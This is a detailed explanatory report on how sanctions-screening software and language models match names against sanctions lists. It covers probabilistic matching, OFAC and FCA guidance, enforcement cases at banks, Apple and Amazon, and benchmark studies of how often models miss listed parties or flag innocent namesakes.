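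The birth dates also agree. For this field, m is 0.9 and u is 1/20,000, because 55 years of possible birth dates contain about 20,000 days. The agreement multiplies the odds by 18,000 and adds 14.1 to the weight. The total weight is now 7.4, which gives a probability of about 99.4 percent.

Suppose the customer really is the listed person, but a clerk swapped the day and month of the birth date, so that 4 March became 3 April. The program counts the date as a disagreement, which multiplies the odds of a match by about 0.1 instead of 18,000. The estimated probability of a match falls to about 0.1 percent, lower than if the bank had no birth date.

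The program can avoid this by treating a swapped date as a separate result. If clerks swap the day and month in 2 percent of true matches, m for a swap is 0.02. The chance that a different person has exactly the swapped date is still about 1 in 20,000. A swap then multiplies the odds of a true match by 400, which brings the probability to 79 percent.

Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. Above the upper one, the program links the records, and below the lower one it treats them as different. It sends everything in between to a person. They proved that, for any achievable limits on the two kinds of error, ranking pairs by m/u and cutting the ranking in two places leaves the fewest pairs for manual review. If the bank sets its thresholds at 0.5 and 95 percent, the example works out as follows:

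| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Name agrees, no birth date** | 950 | 0.9% | Review |
| **Name and birth date agree** | 950 × 18,000 | 99.4% | Match |
| **Name agrees, date counts as different** | 950 × 0.1 | 0.1% | Non-match |
| **Name agrees, program recognises the swap** | 950 × 400 | 79% | Review |

A tool with a single threshold has no review zone. The pump maker's agent received only "no results", and would have received the same response whether the closest entry had just missed the threshold or had nothing in common with the supplier. If the tool had also returned near misses, the agent could have investigated them.

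The results depend heavily on the starting odds. If the bank served a trade in which 1 customer in 1,000 was a true match for the entry, agreement on the name alone would raise the probability to 49 percent. The value of u also varies within a field. Officials sometimes record 1 January when they don't know a person's birthday, so many people share that date in the records. If 1 person in 1,000 had the same recorded 1 January birth date, agreement on both name and birth date would give a probability of about 90 percent instead of 99.4 percent.

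### Two men called Khalid Mehmood

The two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list also share a country and a sanctions programme. Their records differ only in their fathers' names, their identity numbers and their addresses, one in Lahore and the other in Attock. The rule-based program that scored the pair at 0.98 combines 18 measures, including similarity of names, dates and shared identifiers. Smith and colleagues say that a method cannot get this pair right unless it looks for conflicts within each field.

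The researchers had set the threshold at 0.15, in keeping with OpenSanctions' preference for catching every possible match and letting analysts remove the false ones. Raising it would not have separated the two men, because a score of 0.98 would have passed almost any threshold.

Fellegi and Sunter's model gives more weight to conflicts. If a person's identity number agrees in 99 percent of true matches, a disagreement cuts the odds that two records match to about a hundredth of their previous value. The model also gives less weight to common names. If one person in 200 shared the name, agreement would multiply the odds by 190 instead of 950.

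The model has a weakness with namesakes because, in its usual form, it assumes that chance agreements in different fields are independent. Khalid Mehmood is a much more common name in Pakistan than in most countries, so it is not surprising if two records with that name also share the country. A program that multiplies the odds for name and country will count some of the same evidence twice.

### How a matching error becomes a breach

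A company can breach sanctions because its software fails to link a listed party to that party's own entry on the list, as happened with Jelvano. The candidate search may skip the entry, the match score may fall below the threshold, or a reviewer may clear the alert because of a mistyped birth date.

A company can also breach sanctions by matching a listed party to an innocent namesake's record, as the pump maker would have done if its agent had mistaken the Brescia firm's register entry for Jelvano's. The misleading record may be in the company's own files. Many companies keep a "false hit list" of customers and suppliers that triggered alerts but turned out to be innocent, and their screening software suppresses further alerts about them. Suppose the pump maker had once bought from Zelvano Idraulica and put it on such a list. If the agent filed Jelvano's order under Zelvano's record, the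 software could suppress an alert that would otherwise have stopped the payment.

OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance* (2015) accepts lists of cleared parties as legitimate but recommends reviewing them regularly. Software should not automatically suppress an alert when a new or amended sanctions entry resembles a cleared party. A change in a customer's ownership, address or birth date should also prompt a new check. An agent that saves its decisions could follow this advice by storing each clearance with the supplier's registration number and the list entry it ruled out, because a note that "Zelvano" is clear would be too vague to reuse safely.

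When an agent searches a sanctions list, loose matching is safer for the company, because a false match only raises an alert that someone can clear. Loose matching is dangerous when the agent looks for evidence that a supplier is innocent, because a false match can end the investigation. For that search, the agent should require an identifier as specific as a registration number.

### The harm to innocent namesakes

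Loose matching against a sanctions list also harms people who are not on it. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law, and agreed on a price for a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and the credit agency TransUnion reported that his name matched one in OFAC's database. A salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name. Ramirez later cancelled a trip to Mexico.

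TransUnion's software compared only first and last names when it checked people against the sanctions list. *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned 8,185 people whose files contained the resulting alerts. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only 1,853 of them could sue over the accuracy of the alerts, because TransUnion had sent only those people's reports to other businesses during the seven months at issue. The majority compared the other files to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

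Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent describes an earlier case in which TransUnion matched Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. An appeals court called the company's failure to compare the available birth dates "reprehensible". Afterwards TransUnion changed the wording from "match" to "potential match" and required both names to match exactly, but it still did not compare birth dates. Requiring exact matches made the product more likely to miss listed people whose names had a variant spelling, and it did not protect innocent people who had exactly the same name as someone on the list. Thomas noted that TransUnion could not confirm that any of the alerts it had sold was accurate.

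The majority's distinction is useful in designing an agent. An agent that reports a possible match to a colleague keeps the information inside the company while someone checks it. If the agent instead tells a car dealer or another supplier that the person may be on a terrorist list before anyone has compared birth dates, it can damage an innocent person's reputation.

### OFAC's steps for reviewing an alert

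In September 2026 OFAC rewrote its guidance on how to judge a possible match. It recommends six steps:

1. Find out which list the alert refers to. If another agency maintains the list, contact that agency.
2. Check whether the alert concerns a listed name. If it concerns a sanctioned country or government, or an unlisted company that the 50 percent rule may block, consider escalating it before doing anything else.
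3. Compare the whole list entry with everything known about the other party, and ask for more documents if necessary. If the company can reasonably determine that the match is not valid, it may proceed.
4. If the match is exact, or close with several similarities, and nothing rules it out, follow the company's procedures for likely matches. Once the match is confirmed, check whether a licence or exemption permits the transaction.
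5. If nothing permits it, block the property or reject the transaction, depending on what the sanctions require.
6. Report the blocked property or rejected transaction to OFAC, and keep records of how the company investigated the match and what information it relied on.

The third and fourth steps require the most judgement. A different birth date, nationality or identity number suggests a false match, as does a partial name match. A shared address is weak evidence of a match, because many businesses can register at the same one. A different city does not rule out a match if the full name, birth date and country all agree. Like Fellegi and Sunter's method, OFAC's approach weighs agreements against conflicts across the whole record, but it does not assign numbers to them.

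The previous version told companies to call OFAC's hotline if they found several similarities. OFAC now says it does not confirm matches or false positives, so companies have to decide for themselves. An agent that cannot settle a match must pass it to someone at the company with the authority to decide, and list which details agree, which conflict and which are missing.

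## How often screening misses listed parties

Nobody knows how often sanctions screening misses a listed party. Tests by Britain's financial regulator suggest that firms' software handles names well when they are spelled exactly as on the list, but noticeably worse after small changes. Enforcement cases reveal some of the causes of misses, including some much simpler than a Russian name having two English spellings.

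### Why the true miss rate is unknown

A bank can count the listed parties its screening caught but not the ones it missed, because their files show the same "no match" result as those of ordinary customers. A bank that confirmed ten matches last year may have caught every listed party that applied, or only half of them.

A result of zero matches is just as hard to interpret. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, collects data on their screening. According to the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 95 percent of the firms that screened had found no true matches among their clients since 2022, and 98 percent had found none among the payments they screened. Most of these firms probably had no listed clients, but a firm whose software missed every listed client would also report zero matches.

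A bank could investigate a sample of the customers that its software cleared, but listed parties are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. If 1 cleared customer in 100,000 is a listed party, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including any. The investigators would also need better information than the software had to catch what it missed.

Regulators and researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. In a seeded test, they run listed names, some of them altered, through a firm's software and count how many it flags. This measures the detection rate only for the names and alterations the testers chose. It does not measure how often such names turn up among customers, or how often an analyst mistakenly clears a correct alert.

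Enforcement cases involve real misses, and the official releases often explain what went wrong, but there are too few cases to estimate a miss rate. OFAC issued 14 enforcement actions in 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Some cases also provide no evidence about matching software, such as IMG Academy's, because the academy had no screening in place.

Companies also discover old misses when they improve their software and rerun it on past records, called a lookback. In a 2014 settlement with Bank of America, OFAC noted that the bank found most of the apparent violations while correcting a faulty screening process. A lookback gives only a minimum count, because the new software will have gaps too. The count for a given year also keeps growing after the year ends. Of the breaches that firms reported to the FCA in 2025, 35 percent involved activity from earlier years.

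### The UK regulator's tests with altered names

The FCA tests screening software with a tool it built. According to UK Finance, a trade association for banks, firms load artificial data into their own screening systems, and the results show whether those systems can identify the sanctioned parties in it.

By September 2023 the FCA had assessed more than 90 firms using these tests and other checks. *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) reported that most of the firms reviewed had fuzzy matching, but some systems still missed listed people because of minor variations in their names. Other systems raised no alert for certain names on the official list, and some firms could not give a good reason why. The FCA did not publish any percentages.

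It did so in May 2026, when its reviews covered more than 150 firms. When the test names matched the list exactly, 90 percent of the alerts correctly identified the sanctioned party. When the names were changed slightly, such as by minor spelling variations, 75 percent did. Both figures improved during the testing.

Miss rates of 10 percent for exact names and 25 percent for altered ones are an interpretation of the FCA's figures. As worded, the figures are shares of alerts, and a missed name raises no alert. If a tester plants 100 listed names and the software raises 40 alerts, 36 of them correct, then 90 percent of the alerts are correct, but the software has missed 64 names. However, the FCA presents its figures as evidence of how well firms identify sanctioned parties, so they may well be detection rates.

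Even if that interpretation is right, the 25 percent applies only to slight changes. Names that have passed through several languages can be harder to match. For example, Huyut's fuzzy search found 69 percent of the Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. The name Jelvano Hydraulics differs even more from the listed one.

The failures on exact names are more surprising, and the FCA found several settings that could explain them. Some systems excluded one-word names by default, which would remove many of the nicknames that the UN lists as aliases. Some also excluded names containing digits. In certain systems, names that exceeded the character limit failed without raising an alert.

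Titles also caused missed matches. Suppose the list has "Colonel Orlan Tabesh" and the customer's file has "Orlan Tabesh". The customer's name is spelled correctly, but adding "Colonel" and a space takes eight edits. The longer name has 20 characters, so the similarity is 60 percent, below most thresholds. A program that removed titles from both names before comparing them would score the pair at 100 percent.

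In several cases, firms had to ask their software vendor why a name had not produced an alert. A company that gives its agent a purchased screening tool may have to do the same, because "no results" can mean that the tool skipped the name.

### Bank of Scotland and the passport spelling

On 6 February 2023 a British citizen whom the UK had sanctioned in December 2020 opened a current account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland. The bank's software raised no sanctions alert. The customer used a UK passport as identification, and the name on it differed from the sanctions list by one changed letter and one extra letter in the forename, one changed letter in the surname, and a missing middle name. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty*, the changed letters are common equivalents in English spellings of Russian names.

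A different check did match the name. Banks also screen for politically exposed persons, who hold or have held prominent public positions and may present a higher risk of corruption. For this check, the bank's parent company, Lloyds Banking Group, used a commercial list that included the passport spelling, and it raised an alert on 7 February. Lloyds did not use a commercial list for sanctions screening, so that system lacked the spelling.

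A reviewer began work on that alert on 20 February and learned from news coverage that the customer was a sanctioned person. But the reviewer concluded that both the UK and the EU had since removed the customer from their lists, when only the EU had. The bank's instructions did not explicitly require staff to pass every possible sanctions connection to a sanctions team, and the account stayed open. The bank restricted it on 24 February, after an internal investigation of a related account identified the customer.

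By then the bank had processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39. Of that sum, £75,000 entered the account between 20 and 24 February, when the bank already had the decisive information. Better name matching could have stopped every payment, and even without it, a correct reading of the news search could have stopped up to 97 percent of the money.

In November 2025 OFSI fined Lloyds £160,000, reduced from £320,000 because the bank had disclosed the breach promptly and voluntarily. OFSI found that from 20 February the bank had reasonable cause to suspect a breach. It also criticised Lloyds for not adding known spelling variants to its sanctions screening. British rules do not require firms to buy a commercial list, but OFSI expects firms more exposed to sanctions to buy one or add the variants themselves.

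An agent could repeat both of the bank's mistakes. It might find an alternative spelling of a supplier's name in a company register and never enter it in the sanctions search. It might also read that a government has lifted sanctions on someone and not check which government it was, or whether the person is still on the list its own company must follow.

The passport used the same alphabet as the list, but the FCA also found firms whose systems could not easily detect names with non-Latin characters, partly because the firms had done little testing. Adding spelling variants or loosening the match will not help software that cannot read Cyrillic or Arabic.

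### Trivial differences at Apple and Amazon

Apple failed to match "SIS DOO" with "SIS d.o.o.", even though both names are in the same alphabet. Apple blamed the difference between upper and lower case in "d.o.o.", the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".

OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) explains that Apple had the same address on file for the company as the one in the list entry. OFAC had also sanctioned the company's majority owner on the same day. His full name was in Apple's records as an "account administrator", but Apple screened only the people it had recorded as developers. Comparing addresses, or screening every name on the account, could have exposed the match that Apple missed when it compared company names.

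Apple identified SIS as a possible match in February 2017, two years after the listing, after improving its screening tool. By then SIS had transferred some of its apps to a company incorporated days after the listing. Apple's finance team immediately stopped paying the original account, but Apple kept paying the second company for months. Apple later reconfigured the tool to account for capital letters, spelling variations and different countries' company suffixes, and began reviewing the settings every year.

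The Apple case has at least one close precedent. Report on Supply Chain Compliance (2020), a trade publication, compares it with OFAC's 2018 case against Cobham Holdings, which screened a customer, found no match and then sold to a listed party.

Amazon's failures were broader. Between 2011 and 2018 it accepted orders from listed people and from places under US sanctions, including Crimea, Iran and Syria. Its screening software raised no alert for addresses in "Yalta, Krimea" because it recognised neither the spelling "Krimea" nor the city's name (OFAC, 2020). It also failed to flag some orders for delivery to Iranian embassies in other countries.

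In several hundred instances, Amazon's software missed listed people whose names and addresses were spelled correctly. OFAC attributed most of the violations to a failure to analyse all the relevant customer and transaction data. Looser matching does not help if the software never compares that data. The orders were mostly for cheap retail goods and totalled about $269,000 over seven years. Amazon disclosed the violations voluntarily and paid $134,523. OFAC suggested that companies relying heavily on automated screening test it routinely and make sure it handles common misspellings.

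Before relying on a purchasing agent's search tool, a company could test it with several names copied from the current list, then with the same names in capitals, without punctuation or with a different company suffix. If the tool misses the copied names, it has a more basic fault than poor fuzzy matching.

### Missing details and outdated lists

A correct name can still fail to raise an alert if other details are missing or wrong. The FCA found customer records in which the birth date was missing, incomplete or a placeholder that staff had entered.

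The harm from a placeholder depends on how the software uses it. Kim and Yang's *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* (2024) describes a common way of scoring individuals that gives up to 70 points for the name, 15 for the birth date and 15 for the place of birth. A partial name match earns some points, but the birth date and place earn none unless they match exactly. Suppose a listed person opens an account under the listed name, with the correct birthplace, but the bank's file has a placeholder birth date. The score is 70 + 15 = 85, which is below the threshold of 87.5 used in the paper's main experiment, so the software raises no alert. If the software treated the placeholder as missing data and scored only the other two fields, the customer would score 85 out of a possible 85.

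Sanctions lists can also be incomplete or out of date. In July 2026, OFAC removed 84 parties from its main list, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Some had died or gone out of business, and others had been listed for more than 20 years without enough identifying information to screen for them effectively. OFAC also improved the details in 22 entries and cleared up 18 sets of duplicates.

Even perfect matching software will miss a party that is not in its copy of the list. About two-thirds of the firms in the FCA's proactive reviews said they updated their copy within a day of being notified of a change to the sanctions list. The regulator's tests also found errors and omissions in lists supplied by vendors.

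An outdated sanctions list can lead to breaches within a day. In October 2026 Bank of America agreed to pay OFAC $11,662,930 over 475 apparent violations. Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), a summary on a specialist website, describes two failures to update the list. On 7 February 2025 the bank's systems did not load the previous day's additions, and that day the bank processed 26 transactions worth $146,543 for a ship management company under counter-terrorism sanctions.

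The earlier failure lasted five weeks in May and June 2023, when an error at a vendor kept changes to OFAC's list out of the bank's file. The bank processed six transactions for listed companies and did not notice the error until July, about a month after another US bank had blocked one of the payments. If every bank in the chain had used the same vendor's file, the payment might have gone through and the error might have lasted longer. An agent's records should therefore include the date of the list it searched, so the company can repeat the affected searches if it learns the list was out of date.

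### Thresholds and the cost of more alerts

Companies can also miss listed parties because they have set their software to produce fewer alerts. Kim and Yang studied this trade-off in an early experiment, building a simple screening program and testing it on 500 invented customer records. Fifty records were copies of people and organisations on sanctions lists, 100 described innocent customers made to resemble listed parties, and 350 described ordinary people, companies and institutions.

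The first version of the program measured edit distance and gave each field a fixed weight. In the second version, natural language processing (software that analyses human language) set the weights after examining the data. Both used a threshold of 87.5:

| | Fixed weights | Weights set by language processing |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed customers missed, out of 50** | 6 | 0 |
| **Innocent customers flagged, out of 450** | 161 | 261 |
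| **Matching names and aliases found, out of 303** | 146 (48%) | 215 (71%) |

The last row is lower because many listed parties have several names, and the researchers counted a customer as caught if the program matched any of them. An alias can be so different from the official name that comparing letters will not connect the two.

The second version caught every listed customer, but it also flagged 58 percent of the innocent ones, up from 36 percent. At that rate, a bank with a million innocent customers would have to review 580,000 of them. A real bank would probably flag a smaller share, because fewer of its customers would resemble listed parties and its software would be more sophisticated. The miss rates do not apply to banks either. The first version missed 6 customers whose details the researchers had copied from the lists, which suggests it was very basic.

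In a pilot test on 350 of the records, Kim and Yang raised the threshold from 85 to 90 in the version with language processing. The number of innocent customers flagged fell from 212 to 149, but the program no longer caught one listed organisation, whose name scored 89.79. Another method, which compared names by cosine similarity, flagged no innocent customers but missed five listed ones.

Kim and Yang argue that preventing misses justifies the extra alerts, although they suggest that a bank already struggling with its workload might keep the older method. A heavy workload can also cause misses. Suppose a bank's software raises alerts on 90 percent of listed customers, and its analysts correctly identify 95 percent of those. The bank catches 85.5 percent overall. If it lowers the threshold, the software might catch 98 percent, but analysts hurrying through three times as many alerts might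 identify only 85 percent of those, which would reduce the bank's overall rate to 83.3 percent.

The FCA describes a bank where analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped a required step for escalating sanctions concerns. They missed a connection to the sanctioned owner of several ships, and the bank processed salary payments linked to work on those ships. At Bank of America, an analyst wrongly dismissed an alert about a newly sanctioned person who owned a business with an account there. The bank rescreened the account four months later, but the exercise produced more alerts than the bank could handle, and nobody recognised the problem for another ten months.

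According to Mr. Sanctions, Bank of America's customer screening system ranked alerts as low or medium priority even when the name and birth date both matched a listed person exactly. The bank reviewed those alerts late, and three listed people made 31 transactions through their accounts between September 2021 and February 2024. The bank corrected the ranking six months after it identified the problem.

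Another of the bank's rules, much like a false hit list, automatically released an alert if it met the same criteria as one that an analyst had already cleared, even by mistake. The bank processed 403 payments worth $14.3 million through 35 blocked banks, mainly because of this rule, delays in updating its filter, and analysts who mistook real matches for false ones.

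## Language models as judges of a match

The pump maker's agent ran on a language model, but its search returned no list entry for the model to judge. If the entry had come up, the model might have translated "gidravlika" from Russian as "hydraulics", which a program that counts letters cannot do. In published tests, language models flag far fewer innocent parties than fuzzy matching or simple rules do. The share of true matches they miss varies widely, even for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-4o missed about 1 percent in one test and almost 30 percent in another.

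### Fewer false alerts on company names

Allen and Hatfield, who work at the US Federal Reserve Board, took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They paired each one with an identical copy, an unrelated name or address, a variant with the same meaning, and a lookalike with a different meaning, making 2,756 pairs. GPT-4o proposed the variants and lookalikes, and the researchers checked them in small batches. Eight other models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four developers, then scored every pair from 0 to 100.

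The best of the older methods was a weighted ratio, which runs several fuzzy comparisons and keeps the highest adjusted score. Across match thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger language models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than this method and found 11 percent more of the true matches. The smaller models found about as many matches and cut false positives by 80 percent.

Much of the models' gain in detection came from handling differences in the text that ordinary software can remove. On the raw text, the models found 40 percent more matches than the average fuzzy method. After the researchers cleaned the text, the lead shrank to about 17 percent. Cleaning had little effect on the models' advantage on false positives, because it does not help tell lookalikes apart.

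The models' scores clustered near 0 and 100, so raising the threshold from 80 to 95 hardly changed their results, whereas the fuzzy methods lost many true matches. The clustering makes a threshold easy to choose, but it removes most of the middling scores that a company could use to pick pairs for human review. If a model wrongly treats Jelvano and Zhelvano as different companies, it will probably score the pair near 0, and lowering the threshold slightly will not recover the match.

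Language models are also slow. The larger ones took an average of 180 seconds to make 400 comparisons, which the fuzzy methods finished in about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade, which uses fast methods for easy pairs and a language model for the rest. It accepts identical strings as matches and calculates the weighted ratio for the others. It rejects pairs that score below 45, accepts those that score above 98, and sends only the pairs in between to the model. The cascade cut the average time to 99 seconds with almost no change in accuracy.

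If the weighted ratio gave Jelvano Hydraulics and the innocent firm in Brescia about the same scores as edit distance did, in the 60s and 70s, both pairs would go to the model, which could use its knowledge of Russian and Italian to tell them apart. A translated name might never reach the model. "Severny Veter" means "North Wind" in Russian, but the two names share so few letters that the cascade would reject the pair first. The researchers chose the bounds of 45 and 98 based on results from their own data, so another company would need to set its own.

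The test names came from six mainly English-speaking countries and from France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Allen and Hatfield left out personal names because the lists contain so many phonetic spellings of them. They note that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on OFAC's lists. Their results are therefore weak evidence about names like Zhelvano's, though they are good evidence about abbreviations and lookalikes.

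### Why a better F1 can mean more missed matches

Smith and colleagues tested models on real records, drawn from 755,540 pairs that OpenSanctions had labelled as the same party or different parties. They ranked the methods mainly by F1, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of declared matches that are correct. It can be written as:

F1 = 2 × correct matches ÷ (2 × correct matches + false matches + missed matches)

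The formula gives a false match and a missed match the same weight, though in sanctions screening a missed match is usually the costlier error. Results for four of the methods, each with its standard settings, show the effect:

| | F1 | Recall | Missed matches per 1,000 pairs | False matches per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based program** | 91.3% | 99.4% | 4 | 141 |
| **GPT-4o** | 99.0% | 99.1% | 7 | 9 |
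| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B** | 97.8% | 99.3% | 5 | 30 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 95.5% | 92.1% | 61 | 6 |

Claude Opus 4.5 made 67 errors per 1,000 pairs and the rule-based program made 145, so Claude had the better F1 score. But Claude missed about fifteen times as many true matches as the rule-based program. A program that called every pair a match would miss no true matches and still reach an F1 of 87 percent, because 77 percent of the pairs are true matches.

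GPT-4o offers a much better trade-off, since it missed slightly more matches than the rules did but made about one-fifteenth as many false matches. A company choosing between these methods should first decide how many missed matches it can accept, then compare how many false matches the methods within that limit make.

The standard prompt probably improved the models' recall, because it told them to look for conflicts, ignore missing details, and answer "same" unless they found proof of a difference. A purchasing agent told only to make sure that a supplier is not sanctioned might start from the opposite assumption. Even with the cautious prompt, the models made two typical mistakes. They failed to connect names written in different scripts, and they treated small discrepancies, such as birth dates one day apart, as proof that two people were different.

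The sample leaves out some of the hardest cases. OpenSanctions' candidate search had already discarded pairs with no searchable feature in common, so a recall of 99 percent means 99 percent of the matches that the search could find. Only about 4 percent of the pairs have one name in Latin letters and the other in another script.

About a third of the pairs are records of relationships, such as a politician's term in an office. OpenSanctions merges these automatically once it has merged the people they belong to, so they all count as true matches. Smith and colleagues argue that this raises all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, but that is true only if every method handles such records equally well.

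The high share of true matches also makes precision look better than it would be in practice. GPT-4o wrongly matched about 4 percent of the pairs that were different parties. If a bank had one true match in every 1,000 alerts and the model made errors at the same rate, the model would escalate about 39 innocent customers along with the one listed party. Its precision would fall from 99 percent to about 2.5 percent. The rule-based program would escalate about 615 innocent customers, so the model would still save a great deal of work.

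Smith and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison is approaching a practical ceiling, because F1 rose from 92–94 percent in early 2023 to 98–99 percent in late 2025. However, newer models do not always miss fewer matches. Claude Opus 4.5 was released well after GPT-4o but missed almost nine times as many. Developers have since replaced both models and those Allen and Hatfield used, so neither set of figures gives a miss rate for current systems.

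### Listed people whom the models cleared

Huyut used newer models and a task closer to a bank's daily work. The test had 12,200 invented customer records, of which 1,200 represented people on the UK or EU sanctions lists. Half of these 1,200 had birth dates that matched the list, and the rest had small discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month. A fuzzy search raised alerts, and three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, cleared or escalated each one under a written policy. The policy allowed them to clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else. Small date discrepancies and spelling variants did not count as such evidence.

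Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that cleared customers whose birth dates conflicted with the list and escalated everyone else. The table leaves out a small group of customers whose records contained an error:

| | Listed people wrongly cleared, out of 1,097 | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened | Main reason for wrongly clearing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date rule** | 0 | 24.4 | – |
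| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 21 (1.9%) | 16.9 | Treated small date discrepancies as conflicts |
| **Qwen3.8-Flash-Next** | 24 (2.2%) | 7.0 | Contradicted its own assessment |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 17 (1.5%) | 0.6 | Treated variants as different names |

The error reversed the study's conclusion about safety. To create small discrepancies, Huyut's software sometimes changed one digit of the day of birth. If the result was day 0 or a day after the 28th, it used the 18th instead. A listed person born on 30 May could therefore become a customer born on 18 May, which the policy treats as a real conflict. This happened to 21 of the listed people.

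The date rule cleared these customers, as the policy required, but the analysis counted them as missed matches and gave the rule a miss rate of 1.8 percent. The models escalated nearly all of them, which broke the policy and made the models look as safe as the rule. Before the experiment, Huyut registered a test that a model would pass if the data ruled out a miss rate more than two percentage points above the rule's. All three models passed on the full data.

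Once Huyut removed the faulty customers, the rule missed nobody, and all three models failed the test of being within two points of it. Gemma's miss rate was 1.6 points above the rule's, but the margin of error reached 2.5 points, and for Qwen it reached 3.2. The models may still be within two points of the rule, but this experiment cannot show it. Two faulty customers had also been in the pilot study, where they gave the rule an unexpected miss rate that Huyut did not investigate. The rule could not miss anyone if the data were correct, so any miss was a sign that something was wrong with the test.

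The models failed in different ways. Of DeepSeek's 21 errors, 20 involved small date discrepancies that it should have ignored under the policy. Gemma's errors were mostly about names, where it treated a change of word order or a typing error as a different name. In 17 of Qwen's 24 errors, its written assessment supported escalating the customer, but it cleared the alert. A reviewer who read only the assessment would miss this kind of error, but software could catch it by checking whether the decision follows from the assessment.

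Huyut suggests dividing the work between ordinary software and a language model, though the study did not test this. The software would compare the dates, which it can do without error, whereas the models judged them correctly in just over 98 percent of alerts. The language model would judge only the name, where it has an advantage over the rule. The rule could not tell a different surname from another spelling of the same one, so it escalated everybody with a similar name.

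### Combining the search and the review

The models could review only the people whom the fuzzy search had found. Of the 1,200 listed customers, the search raised an alert on the right entry for 93.1 percent and missed 83. Gemma, the most careful of the three models, escalated 98.5 percent of those alerts and cleared the other 17. The two steps together caught 91.7 percent of the listed customers and let 100 through.

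Huyut also tried a second search based on embeddings, which turn each name into a list of numbers so that software can find similar names even in different scripts. With both searches running, the share of listed people found rose from 69 to 74 percent for Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, and from 90.5 to 96 percent for Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names. Gemma then escalated 20 more listed people than before, whereas a perfect reviewer working only from the original alerts would have escalated 17 more. The pump maker may also benefit more from a search that finds the Zhelvano entry than from a better model to judge it.

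The 8 percent figure applies only to this test and does not estimate how many listed people get past real banks. Huyut divided the customers equally among six kinds of name, so a third of them had names respelled in Turkish. If every name had been exact, the search would have found everyone. The customers were artificial, and the models were moderate in size and ran with reasoning mode off. Larger models that reason before answering might do better.

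### A harder test on real customers

*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 11,846 real cases from TikTok Pay, a payment service. In each case, a customer resembled someone on a watchlist, but only 156 were true matches. GPT-4o, working alone with no knowledge of the company's rules, recognised 110 of the 156, or 70.5 percent. It also wrongly reported a match in 35 percent of the other cases.

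The same model found 99.1 percent of the matches in the OpenSanctions data. The two tests used different records and instructions, so the gap has no single explanation. But a company cannot assume that a model's recall on a public benchmark will hold for its own customers.

He and colleagues then built an agent around GPT-4o that reviews its own first answer. If its confidence is moderate or low, it asks a compliance expert, stores the reply and uses it in later cases. When the researchers allowed 1,000 questions, the agent found 89 percent of the matches. With no limit, it asked 3,121, about one for every four cases, and found 94 percent, missing nine people. Each case took the agent less than half a minute on average, compared with about 12 minutes for a human expert.

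The agent's requests for help depended on its own uncertainty, so a confident mistake would not have triggered one. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might need less guidance. The comparison with people also has a weakness. The researchers scored the human experts at 100 percent, presumably because the experts' decisions served as the correct answers.

### How much evidence a model demands

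A model can misjudge matches in two ways. It may be unable to tell likely matches from unlikely ones, or it may tell them apart but require too much or too little evidence before it answers "same". Changing the threshold can fix only the second problem.

Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, found that much of the trouble with unfamiliar scripts comes from a misplaced threshold for accepting a match. They paired the usual names of 601 people from Wikidata, a public database, with an alias, birth name or nickname, and asked models in several languages whether the two names belonged to one person. Asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1 percent of the true pairs in Latin letters, but only 8.5 percent when the same names were in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. It rejected more than 98 percent of the false pairs in both scripts.

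The model nearly always answered "different". For each pair in Devanagari, the researchers also used its internal scores to measure how strongly it leaned towards "yes". A randomly chosen true pair scored higher than a randomly chosen false pair about 95 percent of the time. The model could therefore rank the pairs well, but its threshold for answering "yes" was far too high.

The researchers then added a constant to every score, which lowered the threshold for accepting a match by the same amount for all pairs. On 120 people held back for testing, the share of true pairs that the model accepted rose from 6 to 81 percent, while the share of false pairs it accepted rose from 1 to 5 percent. For comparison, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to identify the true pairs. Adding the constant closed 87 percent of the accuracy gap between the model's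 answers and the probe's.

Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and a company could not copy this correction to another model. Gemma-2-2B had the opposite bias in the same test, accepting 92 percent of the true pairs and about three-quarters of the false ones, so lowering its threshold for a match would do harm. The high scores for true pairs also do not prove that Qwen knew who the people were. Many of the false pairs had dissimilar names, and a simple program that compared only spelling did as well as the probe. When the false pairs had more similar names, the probe did better than the program, with 91 percent accuracy against 80 percent.

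Gopal and colleagues tried five automatic schemes for converting names to Latin letters before matching them, and none reliably helped. The model improved when given the Latin spelling that people actually use, which the schemes seldom produced. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026), in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, instead train a model to parse the structure of Indian personal names before it learns to match them.

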